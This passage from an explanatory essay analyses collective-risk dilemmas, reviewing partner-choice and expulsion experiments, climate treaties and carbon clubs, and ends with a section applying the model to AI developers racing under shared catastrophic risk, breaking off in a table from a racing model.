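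Commitments may suit the collective-risk dilemma particularly well because the threshold suggests how many to ask for. Take the running example, with eight members and a threshold of five, and let a group play only if at least five members make a binding promise. Assume also that agreements are free to arrange and that everyone gets zero if the group doesn't play. Someone who commits then risks nothing, because she contributes only if the group is going to succeed. With a share x of committers in a large population, committing earns more than free riding when

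b × (chance that exactly M − 1 others commit) > c × (chance that at least M − 1 others commit).

When committers are rare, nearly all the groups that a new committer could help to play have exactly four other committers, so the condition holds and there is no tipping point. Committers spread until they make up about 74 percent of the population. About 87 percent of groups then play and succeed, and everyone earns about 7.4 on average, slightly more than the 7.2 in the stable mixture without commitments. The group only has to count promises, so nobody needs to recognise a free rider beforehand.

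If promises are not binding, fake committers make the count unreliable. In a group with exactly five committers, breaking a promise makes the group fail, so a self-interested member would keep hers even without compensation. If more than five have committed, one of them can save 2 by breaking her promise, so the compensation must exceed 2. The group must still be able to find out who contributed and make the others pay, but it can do this after the contributions are made.

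Models of commitment usually leave enforcement to an institution. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) argues that institutions should encourage people to enter agreements as well as keep them. In the eight-person game, even perfect enforcement would leave about a quarter of the population uncommitted, because compensation applies only to people who have committed.

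## How people choose partners in experiments

The models show which strategies would spread if players copied whoever earned more, but not whether people choose partners in these ways. The outcome-based strategy has some support because it came from an experiment, and a later study found a similar pattern. In both studies, however, people only said whom they would choose. In other experiments, the choice affected people's earnings, but the games had no threshold.

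### Choosing between two robots

Santos and colleagues had 70 people each play a game called For the Record with two robots. The three players form a band and record five albums. Before each album, every player invests either in her instrument, which improves the album, or in marketing, which raises her own profit if the album succeeds. Players who have invested more roll more dice. An album succeeds if the dice rolled for it beat a threshold, which also depends on dice. If it fails, nobody profits from it, and if too many albums fail, the band breaks up and everyone loses their earnings.

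One robot always invested in its instrument, and the other always free rode by investing in marketing. By the last album, average dice rolls would beat the average threshold only if at least two of the three players had invested in their instruments, so the human's choice seemed to decide whether the album succeeded. Investing in the instrument also meant earning less from a success. If the last album succeeded, a player who had always chosen her instrument could expect to earn 3.5, compared with 17.5 for one who had always chosen marketing. In fact, the researchers had scripted the dice so that half of the participants won and half lost.

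Each participant then picked one of the robots for a hypothetical future game:

| | Picked the cooperating robot | Picked the free-riding robot |
|---|---|---|
| After losing | 34 | 1 |
| After winning | 21 | 14 |

Santos and colleagues had expected people to prefer the cooperative robot whether they won or lost. Almost all the losers did prefer it. The winners' preference for it was not statistically significant, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 24 percent of the time if winners were indifferent. The researchers concluded that winners choose the two robots "almost alike".

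The data don't justify that conclusion. Three in five of the 35 winners picked the cooperator, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 74 percent. Even if 70 percent of all winners preferred the cooperator, a study of this size would fail to detect that preference about one time in three. The evidence that winners and losers differ is much stronger, because chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand such studies.

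Participants also gave up nothing by picking the cooperative robot, whereas an outcome-based cooperator who refuses a group misses the game. The losers' answers therefore don't show how many of them would have skipped a game to avoid the free rider.

### Rating possible teams

The researchers' online study came closer to asking whether people would accept a group. They recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play the same game with two artificial agents. Again, one agent cooperated, the other free rode, and the researchers scripted the results. Participants then learned how the members of three hypothetical teams had played before, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to join each. The researchers excluded everyone who had failed questions about the rules or the agents' behaviour, which left 41 people. The published averages imply that 22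 of them had won and 19 had lost:

| Free riders among the two teammates | Average rating by winners | Average rating by losers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| One | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Two | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Winners were much more willing than losers to join a team with one free rider, but less enthusiastic about the team without free riders. A good mood from winning therefore can't fully explain their choices. Hardly anyone wanted to join two free riders, and the small difference between winners and losers in that case was not significant.

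These ratings support the idea that success makes people more tolerant, but winners still rated the team with one free rider two points below the team with none, a significant difference. They were more discerning than the model's outcome-based cooperator, which accepts any group after a success, even one bound to fail. The participant's own contribution could still bring success with one free rider on the team, but probably not with two. People may therefore consider both their last result and the number of free riders, whereas none of the eight strategies in the simulation uses both.

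The study has several weaknesses. It excluded more than half of its participants, which may have made the winners and losers less comparable. For example, losing may have made people pay more attention to what the free rider did, which would have made them more likely to pass the checks. Everyone received four dollars regardless of the result, and the ratings had no consequences.

Every participant in both studies had just played with exactly one free rider. Losers may have become wary because they had someone to blame, whereas an outcome-based cooperator becomes wary after any failure. Testing this would require some participants to lose in a group without free riders.

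### Other reasons for the same answers

Even if people do become more tolerant after a success, their reason may differ from the one in the model, where the strategy spreads because it earns more over many games in changing groups. Participants may have wanted to keep a team that had succeeded and change one that had failed. Or, after a win, they may have mistaken the free-riding robot for a skilled player because it made the largest profits.

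The robot study is not independent support for the model, because the researchers built the model to explain it. The online study found a similar pattern in different people, but the simpler explanations predict that pattern too. A stronger test would vary the cost of contributing, which in the model affects how outcome-based cooperators fare against the other kinds. Both studies used the same high cost.

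### Choosing new groups

In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) had people play for real money and used their preferences to determine who played with whom. Sixteen people at a time played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone received 10 experimental dollars and decided how much to put into a group account. Each dollar in the account paid 40 cents to every member, so contributing a dollar earned the group $1.60 but left the contributor 60 cents worse off.

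After every three rounds, participants saw how much each of the other 15 had contributed on average, and could pay a small fee to rank them as partners. A computer then formed new groups, matching people who had ranked each other highly. In the comparison condition, groups never changed. Two further conditions allowed people to pay to reduce each other's earnings, either in fixed groups or together with regrouping. With 64 people in each condition, the results were:

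| Condition | Average contribution out of 10 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Regrouping | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Fixed groups with punishment | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Regrouping with punishment | 8.1 | 13.8 |

Regrouping and punishment raised contributions by almost the same amount, but people earned more with regrouping. Adding punishment to regrouping raised contributions further but slightly lowered earnings.

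The new groups were perfectly sorted, with the highest contributions in the group that formed first and the lowest in the one that formed last. Sorting alone cannot raise the average contribution, because it only moves contributors between groups, so people must also have given more than they would have in fixed groups. Page and colleagues compared the middle rounds with the last one and inferred that most participants were conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and that a minority cared only about money. Even this minority had reason to contribute before the last regrouping, because a good record could get them into a better group.

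Page and colleagues conclude that voluntary association can reduce free riding when opportunities to enter and leave groups are balanced. People in their experiment could not freely join the group they wanted, which protected cooperators from free riders. Cooperators lacked this protection in the *Mobility and Cooperation* experiment, where anyone could join any group.

### Voting people out

People can also protect an existing group by voting to expel members. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman tested this in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), with groups of 16 that played for 15 rounds. Everyone again received 10 experimental dollars per round, and each dollar contributed paid 20 cents to every member. Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 percent of the available money in the first round to 8 percent in the last.

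In the expulsion condition, members could vote to expel each other after every round except the last. Anyone who received votes from at least half of the group moved to a second group for the rest of the game, where members got half as much money per round and could not vote. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, worth about one real cent.

When the participants from the first condition played again with expulsion, they contributed 83 percent in the first round and about 98 percent by the twelfth. Their earlier experience does not explain this improvement, because newcomers who played with expulsion from the start contributed 87 percent in the first round and at least 90 percent in every later round except the last. When these newcomers played with expulsion again, everyone still in the original group contributed everything from the tenth to the thirteenth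 round.

Groups achieved this with few expulsions. Groups of 16 expelled an average of 4.5 members when they had first played without voting. Those that played with expulsion both times expelled an average of 2.25 members the first time and 1.25 the second. Groups expelled only their lowest contributors, and people who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, usually contributed more afterwards. Average earnings were higher than without expulsion, even counting the expelled members, most of whom soon stopped contributing.

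Voters gave up more than the fee. Each dollar contributed paid every member the same amount regardless of the group's size, so expelling someone who gave nothing brought no immediate gain. Most expelled people had contributed something, just over 6 dollars on average in the round before their expulsion. If they had kept contributing that much, every other member would have earned 1.20 dollars per round from it. Voters therefore gave up income to exclude them, as strict cooperators do when they refuse a group that would have succeeded.

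In this game, if everyone cared only about their own earnings and knew that the others did too, nobody would vote to expel anyone and the threat of expulsion would be empty. Cinyabuguma and colleagues infer that some people have other motives, such as annoyance at free riding. People who contributed more tended to cast fewer votes against low contributors, so those with these other motives were not mainly the most generous members.

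In the last round, when expulsion was no longer possible, contributions collapsed. This suggests that people had contributed mostly out of fear of expulsion. Contributions fell much less at the end of the regrouping experiment and of another experiment, cited by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, in which researchers grouped high contributors together. Cooperation may last longer when people expect their partners to cooperate than when they fear expulsion.

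Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit*, draw a similar distinction between two possible effects of voluntary participation, sorting people as they enter a partnership and discouraging free riding because partners may leave. The models of strict and outcome-based cooperators include sorting but not deterrence, because their free riders cannot anticipate rejection. Real people can anticipate it, and in the expulsion experiment they contributed more from the first round, before anyone had been expelled. The models may therefore underestimate how quickly selective cooperators could reduce free riding.

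### Changing links

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) gave people control over their individual connections. Participants in a network decided each round whether to pay to benefit all their neighbours. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed or the researchers reshuffled it at random. It stayed high when people could change their links often, because they tended to cut links with free riders and form new ones with cooperators. This fits the model of Pacheco and colleagues, in which selective links help cooperators only if links change fast enough relative to strategies.

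Frequent changes of partner may also give people a reason to cooperate when their current neighbours do not. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that in changing networks, neighbours' behaviour had little influence on whether people switched to cooperation. They suggest that people switched to attract better partners, which can be worthwhile even for someone surrounded by free riders.

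Cooperating to attract partners works only if others can see it. The 2025 paper *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* reports that partner choice increases cooperation that others can observe but reduces unobserved cooperation that comes from having a stake in a partner's welfare. People who can easily replace a partner have less reason to care how that partner fares. Experiments that display everyone's contributions may therefore overstate how much partner choice would help where contributions are hard to see.

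### Groups that repay or fail together

The experiments on regrouping, expulsion and changing links all used linear payoffs, in which each contribution adds the same amount to others' benefits. Groups had no threshold to reach and faced no risk of losing everything, so these experiments cannot show whether people tolerate free riders more after a success. The robot and online studies had a threshold and a risk of loss, but participants' partner choices were hypothetical. In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, the threshold, the risk and the money were all real, but people could not choose their groups.

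Group loans come closer to combining these features outside the laboratory. Some lenders make borrowers without collateral jointly responsible for the loans of everyone in their group. If one member fails to pay her share, the others must cover it, and if the group does not repay in full, none of its members can borrow again. Each member would still prefer the others to pay. Unlike in the model, other members can make up for a free rider only by paying more than their own shares.

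*Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment* (Foster, Postma and colleagues, 2026) combined many studies of microfinance loans to groups. If partner choice helps, groups should repay better when borrowers choose their own members or screen new ones. The analysis gave a 54 percent probability that this association is positive, which is almost no support, since 50 percent would favour neither direction.

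The finding is also weak evidence that partner choice does not help. Results varied greatly between studies, and almost all of them compared existing groups, which may have differed in other ways. The only experiment among the studies of partner choice found that groups that chose their members repaid less well, but it used an artificial lending game, and Foster and colleagues doubt the game's relevance to real loans. No study recorded whether a group had ever expelled or replaced a member who failed to pay. Foster and colleagues expect this to be more closely related to repayment.

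Partner choice may also improve some groups at the expense of others. If reliable borrowers choose each other, unreliable ones have to form their own groups. Self-formed groups could then include both the best and the worst, yet repay no more often on average than other groups. Comparing averages would not show even a large benefit to the reliable borrowers.

The evidence was stronger for punishment. The analysis gave a 90 percent probability that groups with sanctions for members who failed to pay were more likely to repay, with a central estimate of 89 percent higher odds. For groups whose members monitored each other, the probability of a positive association with repayment was 94 percent. But these estimates were also compatible with no effect, and the studies of sanctions measured whether groups could punish members, not whether they did. The results do not show that a lender would do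 better to encourage punishment than to let borrowers choose their partners.

### When partners differ in what they can offer

So far, a good partner has meant someone willing to contribute, but people also differ in how much they can contribute. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave 336 participants either 75 or 25 units per round. Each unit contributed was multiplied by either 1.7 or 1.3, depending on who contributed it. Participants played in pairs and divided the proceeds equally. This too was a linear public good, in which contributors always got back less than one unit for each unit they put in.

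Every group of eight contained two people of each of the four possible types. In half of the groups, the researchers assigned partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the other half, participants ranked the types before each of the 24 rounds, and the researchers matched them according to their preferences. Most people wanted a partner with both advantages, and the reason is clear from what each partner earns if both contribute everything:

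| Pair | Earnings of each partner |
|---|---|
| Both have both advantages | 127.5 |
| One has both advantages, the other has neither | 80 |
| Neither has any advantage | 32.5 |

Someone with both advantages gains only 5 units by cooperating fully with someone who has neither, compared with keeping her 75 units. With a partner like herself, she gains 52.5. If everyone contributes fully, two people of each kind earn 320 units in total whether they pair with their own kind or the other, so sorting only makes the division less equal.

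When people could choose their partners, those with both advantages played with each other in 73 percent of rounds. Those with neither advantage played with each other in 67 percent of rounds, mostly because nobody else wanted them as partners. They made their own type their first choice in only 17 percent of rounds.

Contributions held up better over time when people could choose partners than when the researchers assigned them. But people contributed less when their partner had neither advantage, which made sorting even worse for the disadvantaged. The most advantaged people earned more than they did with assigned partners, and the least advantaged earned less.

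A free rider can become a more attractive partner by starting to contribute, but someone with few resources can't become one just by being more willing to give. If each group had to raise a fixed amount to avoid a loss, sorting by resources could leave the poorest people in groups that would fail even if every member gave all they had.

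## When refusing to join does not escape the risk

The model of Santos and colleagues assumes that a player who refuses to join a group escapes the danger as well as the free riders. This is reasonable for a hunt or a business venture, which people can skip. It is less reasonable for a flood, because someone living in the valley who refuses to help build a dam can still be flooded.

A lone strict cooperator does better than the free riders around her only because of this assumption. The next three parts each change it in a different way. Their results are new calculations, not published findings, and start from the payoffs in the running example, which are a benefit of 10, a cost of 2, and a penalty of 2.

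### Refusers who still suffer the loss

Suppose that everyone in a dissolved group loses p, just like the free riders in a failed one. Free riders then lose p whether strict cooperators refuse them or not. A strict cooperator also loses p, unless all seven of her companions cooperate, in which case she earns b − c. Her lead over free riders is therefore

(b − c + p) × (chance that all N − 1 others are strict cooperators).

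In a population of 100, this compares with her original lead as follows:

| Strict cooperators | Lead if refusers escape the loss | Lead if refusers suffer it too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.00003 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 80 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 95 | 5.50 | 6.88 |

The lead is exactly zero until there are eight strict cooperators, and even then one of them would find the other seven only about once in 15 billion draws. Once strict cooperators are common, they do better against free riders than before, because a free rider they turn away now loses 2 instead of losing nothing.

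Strict cooperators still never fall behind free riders, so their numbers could grow by chance through the range where they have no advantage. But this requires that refusal carry no penalty at all. If keeping track of free riders reduced a strict cooperator's payoff by just 0.05 per game, she would earn less than they do until there were 50 strict cooperators. In the original model, her early lead would easily have offset that loss.

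Outcome-based cooperators also lose their early advantage. While they are a minority, those who have just had a success join groups that mostly fail, and waste their contributions. Under the formulas of Santos and colleagues, with the new payoff for dissolved groups, they earn up to about 0.03 less than free riders until they make up roughly half of the population. This small gap gives them a tipping point that they did not have before.

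A worse outside option also makes it more sensible to put up with free riders. If w is what a player receives when she stays out, a cooperator gains by joining a group with free riders if its chance of success is greater than

(w + c + p) ÷ (b + p).

The share of these groups that must succeed is one third when staying out brings zero, as found earlier. It falls to one sixth when staying out means losing 2, and would rise to one half if staying out paid 2. A player who can't escape the loss still benefits from refusing, because she saves her contribution. In a population of free riders, she loses 2 by refusing and 4 by joining.

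### When success protects everyone

A dam also protects people who did not help to build it. Suppose a successful coalition of cooperators brings a benefit of 10 to everyone, including outsiders, and everyone loses 2 if no coalition succeeds. Members of a successful coalition then earn 8, after a contribution of c = 2, while outsiders earn 10. Since everyone receives the same benefit or penalty, only the contribution can make their payoffs differ. Cooperators therefore earn c less than outsiders after every success and never earn more.

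This reverses the effect of strictness. Free riders whom everybody refuses get the full benefit while outside the group, instead of ending up with nothing. The more often cooperators succeed, the more reason others have to copy the free riders.

Many benefits lie between these extremes because they are partly excludable. A coalition might keep its best equipment to itself, for example, while everybody gains from the reduced danger. Let e be the share of the protection that a coalition can withhold from outsiders. Full protection is worth b + p, the difference between succeeding and failing, so an outsider earns b − e(b + p) when the coalition succeeds. Members do better than outsiders if

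e(b + p) > c.

In the running example, e has to be more than one sixth:

| Share of the protection withheld | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Member's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| One sixth | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One quarter | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| One half | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 8 | −2 | 10 |

If contributing cost 5 instead of 2, the coalition would have to withhold more than 42 percent, and at a cost of 8, more than 67 percent. The share is smaller when the danger is more serious. With a penalty of 50 and the original cost, withholding a little over 3 percent would be enough. However, some of the most serious dangers are also the hardest to block in one place but not another.

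The condition also applies only after a coalition has succeeded, so it does not help a lone cooperator who has no one to form a coalition with.

### Only one group

In all these cases, a player who refuses one group can still be drawn into another. But sometimes there is only one group and it includes everyone who could contribute, so the population is the same size as the group, which is eight in the running example.

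If this group plays, free riders always earn 2 more than the cooperators beside them. Assortment can make up for this in a large population, but not within a single group. Under the imitation rule described earlier, a cooperator who compares herself with a free rider has about an 88 percent chance of switching to free riding, even if the group needs her contribution to stay above its threshold. If she then switches, everyone's payoff falls sharply, but the remaining cooperators still see free riders earning more than they do.

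The group can stay at exactly five contributors if its members work out the consequences of their own choices, but not if they merely copy whoever is doing best. Each of the five is pivotal, so none wants to stop. None of the three free riders wants to start contributing either, since that would lower her payoff from 10 to 8. The members may still disagree about who should contribute, because there are 56 ways to choose the five.

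When nobody can escape the danger by refusing to join, a veto can only block joint action, not help strict cooperators find better partners. Suppose seven members are willing to contribute and one is not. If the seven go ahead without her contribution, they earn 8 each and she earns 10. If one of the seven vetoes the project, all eight lose 2 each. The veto makes the free rider 12 worse off, but it also makes each cooperator 10 worse off.

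The veto might still work as a threat. A free rider who believed the threat would contribute, since 8 is better than −2. But if she still refuses, the cooperators have a strong reason to go ahead anyway, and she may count on that.

### Why climate treaties stay small

Climate negotiations are close to the single-group case, since all countries share one atmosphere. No court can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied two models of such treaties and concluded that the treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

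A study from FAO, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, works through one of Barrett's examples. Ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Every unit cut benefits all ten equally, and each additional unit costs the country that makes it more than the last. Acting alone, a country considers only its own benefit and cuts 40 units, although 400 would be best for the group. Countries that sign the treaty choose the cuts that are best for the signatories together, so they cut more as their number grows:

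| Signatories | Net benefit of a signatory | Net benefit of an outsider | Net benefit of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins the first two or stays out, and in this example it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three. Those three countries achieve about 12 percent of the gain possible under full cooperation. In a world of 100 such countries, three would still sign, and by the same formulas they would achieve only about 0.1 percent of the possible gain.

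When one country leaves a treaty, the remaining members cut less, which penalises the leaver. The penalty is small because those members do only what is best for themselves. Other cost and benefit functions allow larger treaties, but according to FAO, when many countries are involved, most sign only if the treaty adds little to what they would have done anyway.

The benefits in this example rise smoothly. With a sharp threshold, as in the running example, a coalition just large enough to succeed is stable because it would fail if any member left.

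If countries meet repeatedly, they could agree to cooperate as long as everybody else does, and to stop for good if anyone cheats. In the same example, FAO finds that this threat could sustain full cooperation among any number of countries, provided that they value the next period at least half as much as the current one. But after someone cheated, all of them would gain by dropping the threat and cooperating again. A potential cheater can foresee this, just as a free rider in a single group can doubt a veto.

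If countries use only threats they would still want to carry out, the size of the treaty is limited again. In one set of examples with a different cost function, the largest number of countries that could sustain full cooperation rose from 67 to 102 as the total gains from cooperating fell by more than half. Barrett (1999) reached a similar conclusion with a prisoner's dilemma for many players. Depending on the problem, the limit on the number of countries that could cooperate was anywhere from below three to at least 200, but it was that high only when there was little to gain from cooperating.

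### Making membership worth having

A coalition that cannot withhold a stable climate from outsiders may still be able to withhold tariff-free trade. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that countries agree on a minimum carbon price (a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide emitted) and put a tariff on all imports from countries that do not join. Such a club works only if it can exclude or penalise outsiders without much loss to its members.

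Unlike strict cooperators, the members of such a club cut emissions however many free riders there are. They instead deny outsiders tariff-free access to their markets. Outsiders still enjoy the better climate, since no one can be excluded from it. A country gains by joining if staying out would lose it more in trade than it would save by not cutting emissions.

Nordhaus illustrates this with the United States deciding whether to join a club of all other high-income countries, with a carbon price of 25 dollars. The figures are in billions of dollars per year:

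| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the country would save 8.2 billion by free riding. The tariff raises the benefit of joining by 52.3 billion. Only 15.6 billion of this comes from avoiding the tariff losses it would face as an outsider. The other 36.7 billion is what it would gain as a member by imposing tariffs on the countries still outside.

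Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. A coalition that started with the countries bound by Kyoto Protocol targets also fell apart when it had no way to penalise outsiders. At a carbon price of 25 dollars, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in every region. At 50 dollars, a tariff of 5 percent achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At 100 dollars, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in.

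The club fails at the highest price because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the loss from the tariff does not. Nordhaus estimates that, with every region taking part, emissions would fall by 18 percent at 25 dollars, 36 percent at 50 dollars and 72 percent at 100 dollars. The club is therefore most reliable at low prices, where emissions fall least, although cheaper technology would let it set a higher price.

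Tariffs also reduce second-order free riding, because in the model a country that imposes a small tariff benefits from it. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and proposes changing international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. If outsiders did respond with their own tariffs, members would lose some or all of their trade gains, and each would have a reason to leave enforcement to the others.

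Barrett had already raised a related doubt in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). He agreed that a treaty must enforce participation, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases. *Should the WTO Run International Climate Policy?* (2015), a response to Nordhaus on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, treated clubs as a partial solution and also favoured a piecemeal approach.

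Nordhaus calls the club an idealised solution and stresses the danger to open trade, which took decades of negotiation to achieve. His model also has no catastrophic threshold, the defining feature of a collective-risk dilemma. He notes that with such a threshold, many different combinations of countries could keep emissions at a safe level. An agreement might survive one country leaving but not several countries entering and leaving together. A single group faces the same problem on a smaller scale when choosing five contributors out of eight.

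### Buying protection for oneself

People can sometimes escape a shared danger by protecting themselves individually. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, compare this to villagers who face a flood and can either build one dam for the village or each build a dam around their own house. Staying out of the joint project is then safe, as in the model of Santos and colleagues, but people who stay out must use their own resources to protect themselves.

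Gross and De Dreu tested the choice with 160 people in groups of four. Each person received 100 points over ten rounds and could keep them or put them into a private pool or a shared pool. If the shared pool reached 160 points, everyone in the group kept their remaining points. If it didn't, only people whose private pools had reached a personal target kept theirs. The researchers varied the personal target from 80 points down to 40, which was also each person's fair share of the 160.

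When private protection cost 80 points, 80 percent of participants solved the problem together, but when it cost 40, 99 percent solved it alone. Acting alone wasted nothing at 40 points, because that was no more than a fair share. Participants wasted points at prices in between, because groups on average turned to the joint project only if private protection cost more than about 68 points. People were therefore willing to pay up to 28 points more than a fair share to avoid depending on others.

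Each person who leaves makes the joint project harder for those who remain. If one of the four protects herself, the other three must contribute about 53 points each to reach 160. If two do, the other two must contribute 80 each, which is the most that private protection ever cost. If three do, the last person cannot reach the target even with all her points. A player who fears that others will leave therefore has good reason to leave first, even if nobody intends to free ride.

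When private protection became cheaper, people who had contributed a fair share or more while it was expensive were about as likely to switch to it as those who had contributed less, so the people who protected themselves were not simply the selfish ones. The experiment cannot show whether those who switched feared exploitation, feared that the group would fail or just liked being independent.

In a second experiment, participants could also pay to reduce each other's earnings. This made joint solutions more common but did not reduce free riding. Generous contributors mainly punished people who protected themselves, which was understandable from the contributors' point of view, since free riders at least put something into the shared pool. The self-protectors punished them in return, and groups ended up poorer overall.

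Private protection does more harm when only some people can afford it. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game in which the joint project cost 180 units. With no private option, 78 percent of groups completed the project. When everyone had 90 units and private protection cost 45, no group completed it, but 93 percent of people protected themselves.

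In other groups, two members had 120 units and two had 60. When private protection cost 65 or 75, the poorer members could not buy it, and their combined 120 units would not pay for the joint project either. They needed the richer members, who often contributed nothing. The poorer members gave a larger share of their resources to the joint project than anyone else and were also the most likely to lose everything. Richer members sometimes withdrew their support when the poorer ones contributed little, and the poorer ones then contributed more. Being able to refuse gave the richer members bargaining power, whether or not the people they refused were free riders.

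### How the conditions change the result

With the usual payoffs, the strategy that does best depends on what happens to those who stay out:

| Condition | What it changes | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out is safe and free | Refusers receive zero while failed groups lose 2 or 4 | Strict and outcome-based cooperators, even when rare |
| Refusers suffer the same loss | Strict cooperators have no lead until there are eight of them | None at first; later, cooperators who join groups with free riders if more than one in six of these succeed |
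| Success protects everyone | Cooperators trail by 2 after each success | Free riding |
| The coalition can withhold part of the protection | Members lead if it withholds more than one sixth | Cooperating in a coalition above that share, free riding below it |
| There is only one group | Refusers have nowhere else to go, and a veto blocks everyone | Free riding if players copy each other; a mixture with just enough cooperators if they think ahead |
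| Outsiders face a separate penalty, such as a tariff | Staying out can cost more than contributing | Cooperating, if the penalty is large enough and members will impose it |
| Private protection is cheap | People can be safe without the group | Self-protection, at the expense of those who cannot afford it |

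## AI developers who share a catastrophic risk

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models, and a serious failure at any one of them could harm people everywhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, lists losing control of AI systems and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, and warns that commercial competition can make them worse. Each company would be safer if its rivals slowed down and took more precautions, but a company that slows down could lose revenue and fall behind.

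AI developers who share a catastrophic risk seem to face a collective-risk dilemma, but they lack two things that help selective cooperators in the main model. A company can't escape a general catastrophe by refusing to deal with careless rivals, and it has no other group to join.

### The model in terms of AI companies

| Term in the model | Counterpart among AI companies |
|---|---|
| Contribution | Slowing development, testing for longer, or spending on safety instead of new capabilities |
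| Free riding | Continuing at full speed while others hold back |
| Threshold | The number of developers who must be careful to prevent a catastrophe |
| Penalty | A catastrophe that also harms the careful developers |
| Refusal | Withholding something that a careless developer wants |
| Population | A handful of companies, all in the same group |

The threshold is the hardest of these to determine. If a single careless developer can cause the catastrophe, every developer has to contribute, and the game becomes much like the stag hunt. With the payoffs of the running example, contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all seven others contribute exceeds one sixth. If they decide independently, each must be at least 77 percent likely to contribute. A developer may therefore race because it distrusts its rivals, even if it would gladly hold back along with them.

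AI developers also don't closely resemble the model's population, whose members copy whoever earns more. The heads of a few AI companies instead watch each other and plan ahead.

### What developers can withhold

Protection from a general catastrophe is not excludable, but some other things are. Withholding them can affect the shared risk:

| What a careless developer might want | Who can withhold it | Likely effect on the shared risk |
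|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer that had the incident, until someone publishes them | Higher, because others may repeat the mistake |
| Safety methods | Their inventor, until others learn or copy them | Higher, because the careless developer stays careless |
| Evaluation by outside experts | The evaluators | Higher if they refuse to test, but not if they test and refuse to approve |
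| Computing power | Chip makers, cloud providers and governments | Lower, unless the developer finds another supplier |
| Customers | The customers themselves, or governments that restrict sales | Lower, if lost revenue slows the developer down |

Developers control the first two items most directly, but careful developers should want everybody to have them. Computing power and customers would make better incentives, but other people mostly control those.

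Job applicants can refuse a careless developer too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This is partner choice, and it gives careless companies a reason to improve. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic.

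### Restraint without partner selection

Rival developers may hold back even if they cannot withhold anything from each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when two profit-maximising firms would do so.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Fudenberg and Koh's "safety threshold" is the level of capability that people can handle safely, not a number of contributors. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, but it doesn't depend on the other firm's capability.

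A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. The safety level rises at speed g, as a fraction of full speed. Two limits determine how the firms behave:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Suppose, for example, that full-speed development adds 20 percent a year to a firm's profit and takes 10 percent a year from its rival's, that the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and that the safety level rises half as fast as full-speed development. These proportions come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, with ten years as the unit of time. Suppose also that the disaster rate is the same however far development is above the safety level.

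A firm that slows to the pace of safety gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows down too, it gets 5 of them back. The firms therefore do better by slowing down together if the disaster rate is above 5 percent a year. Above 10 percent, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The table shows what each firm's future is worth, in years of current profit, if both start at the safety level:

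| Yearly disaster rate above the safety level | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace with safety | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| 6% | 3.8 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 9% | 3.4 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
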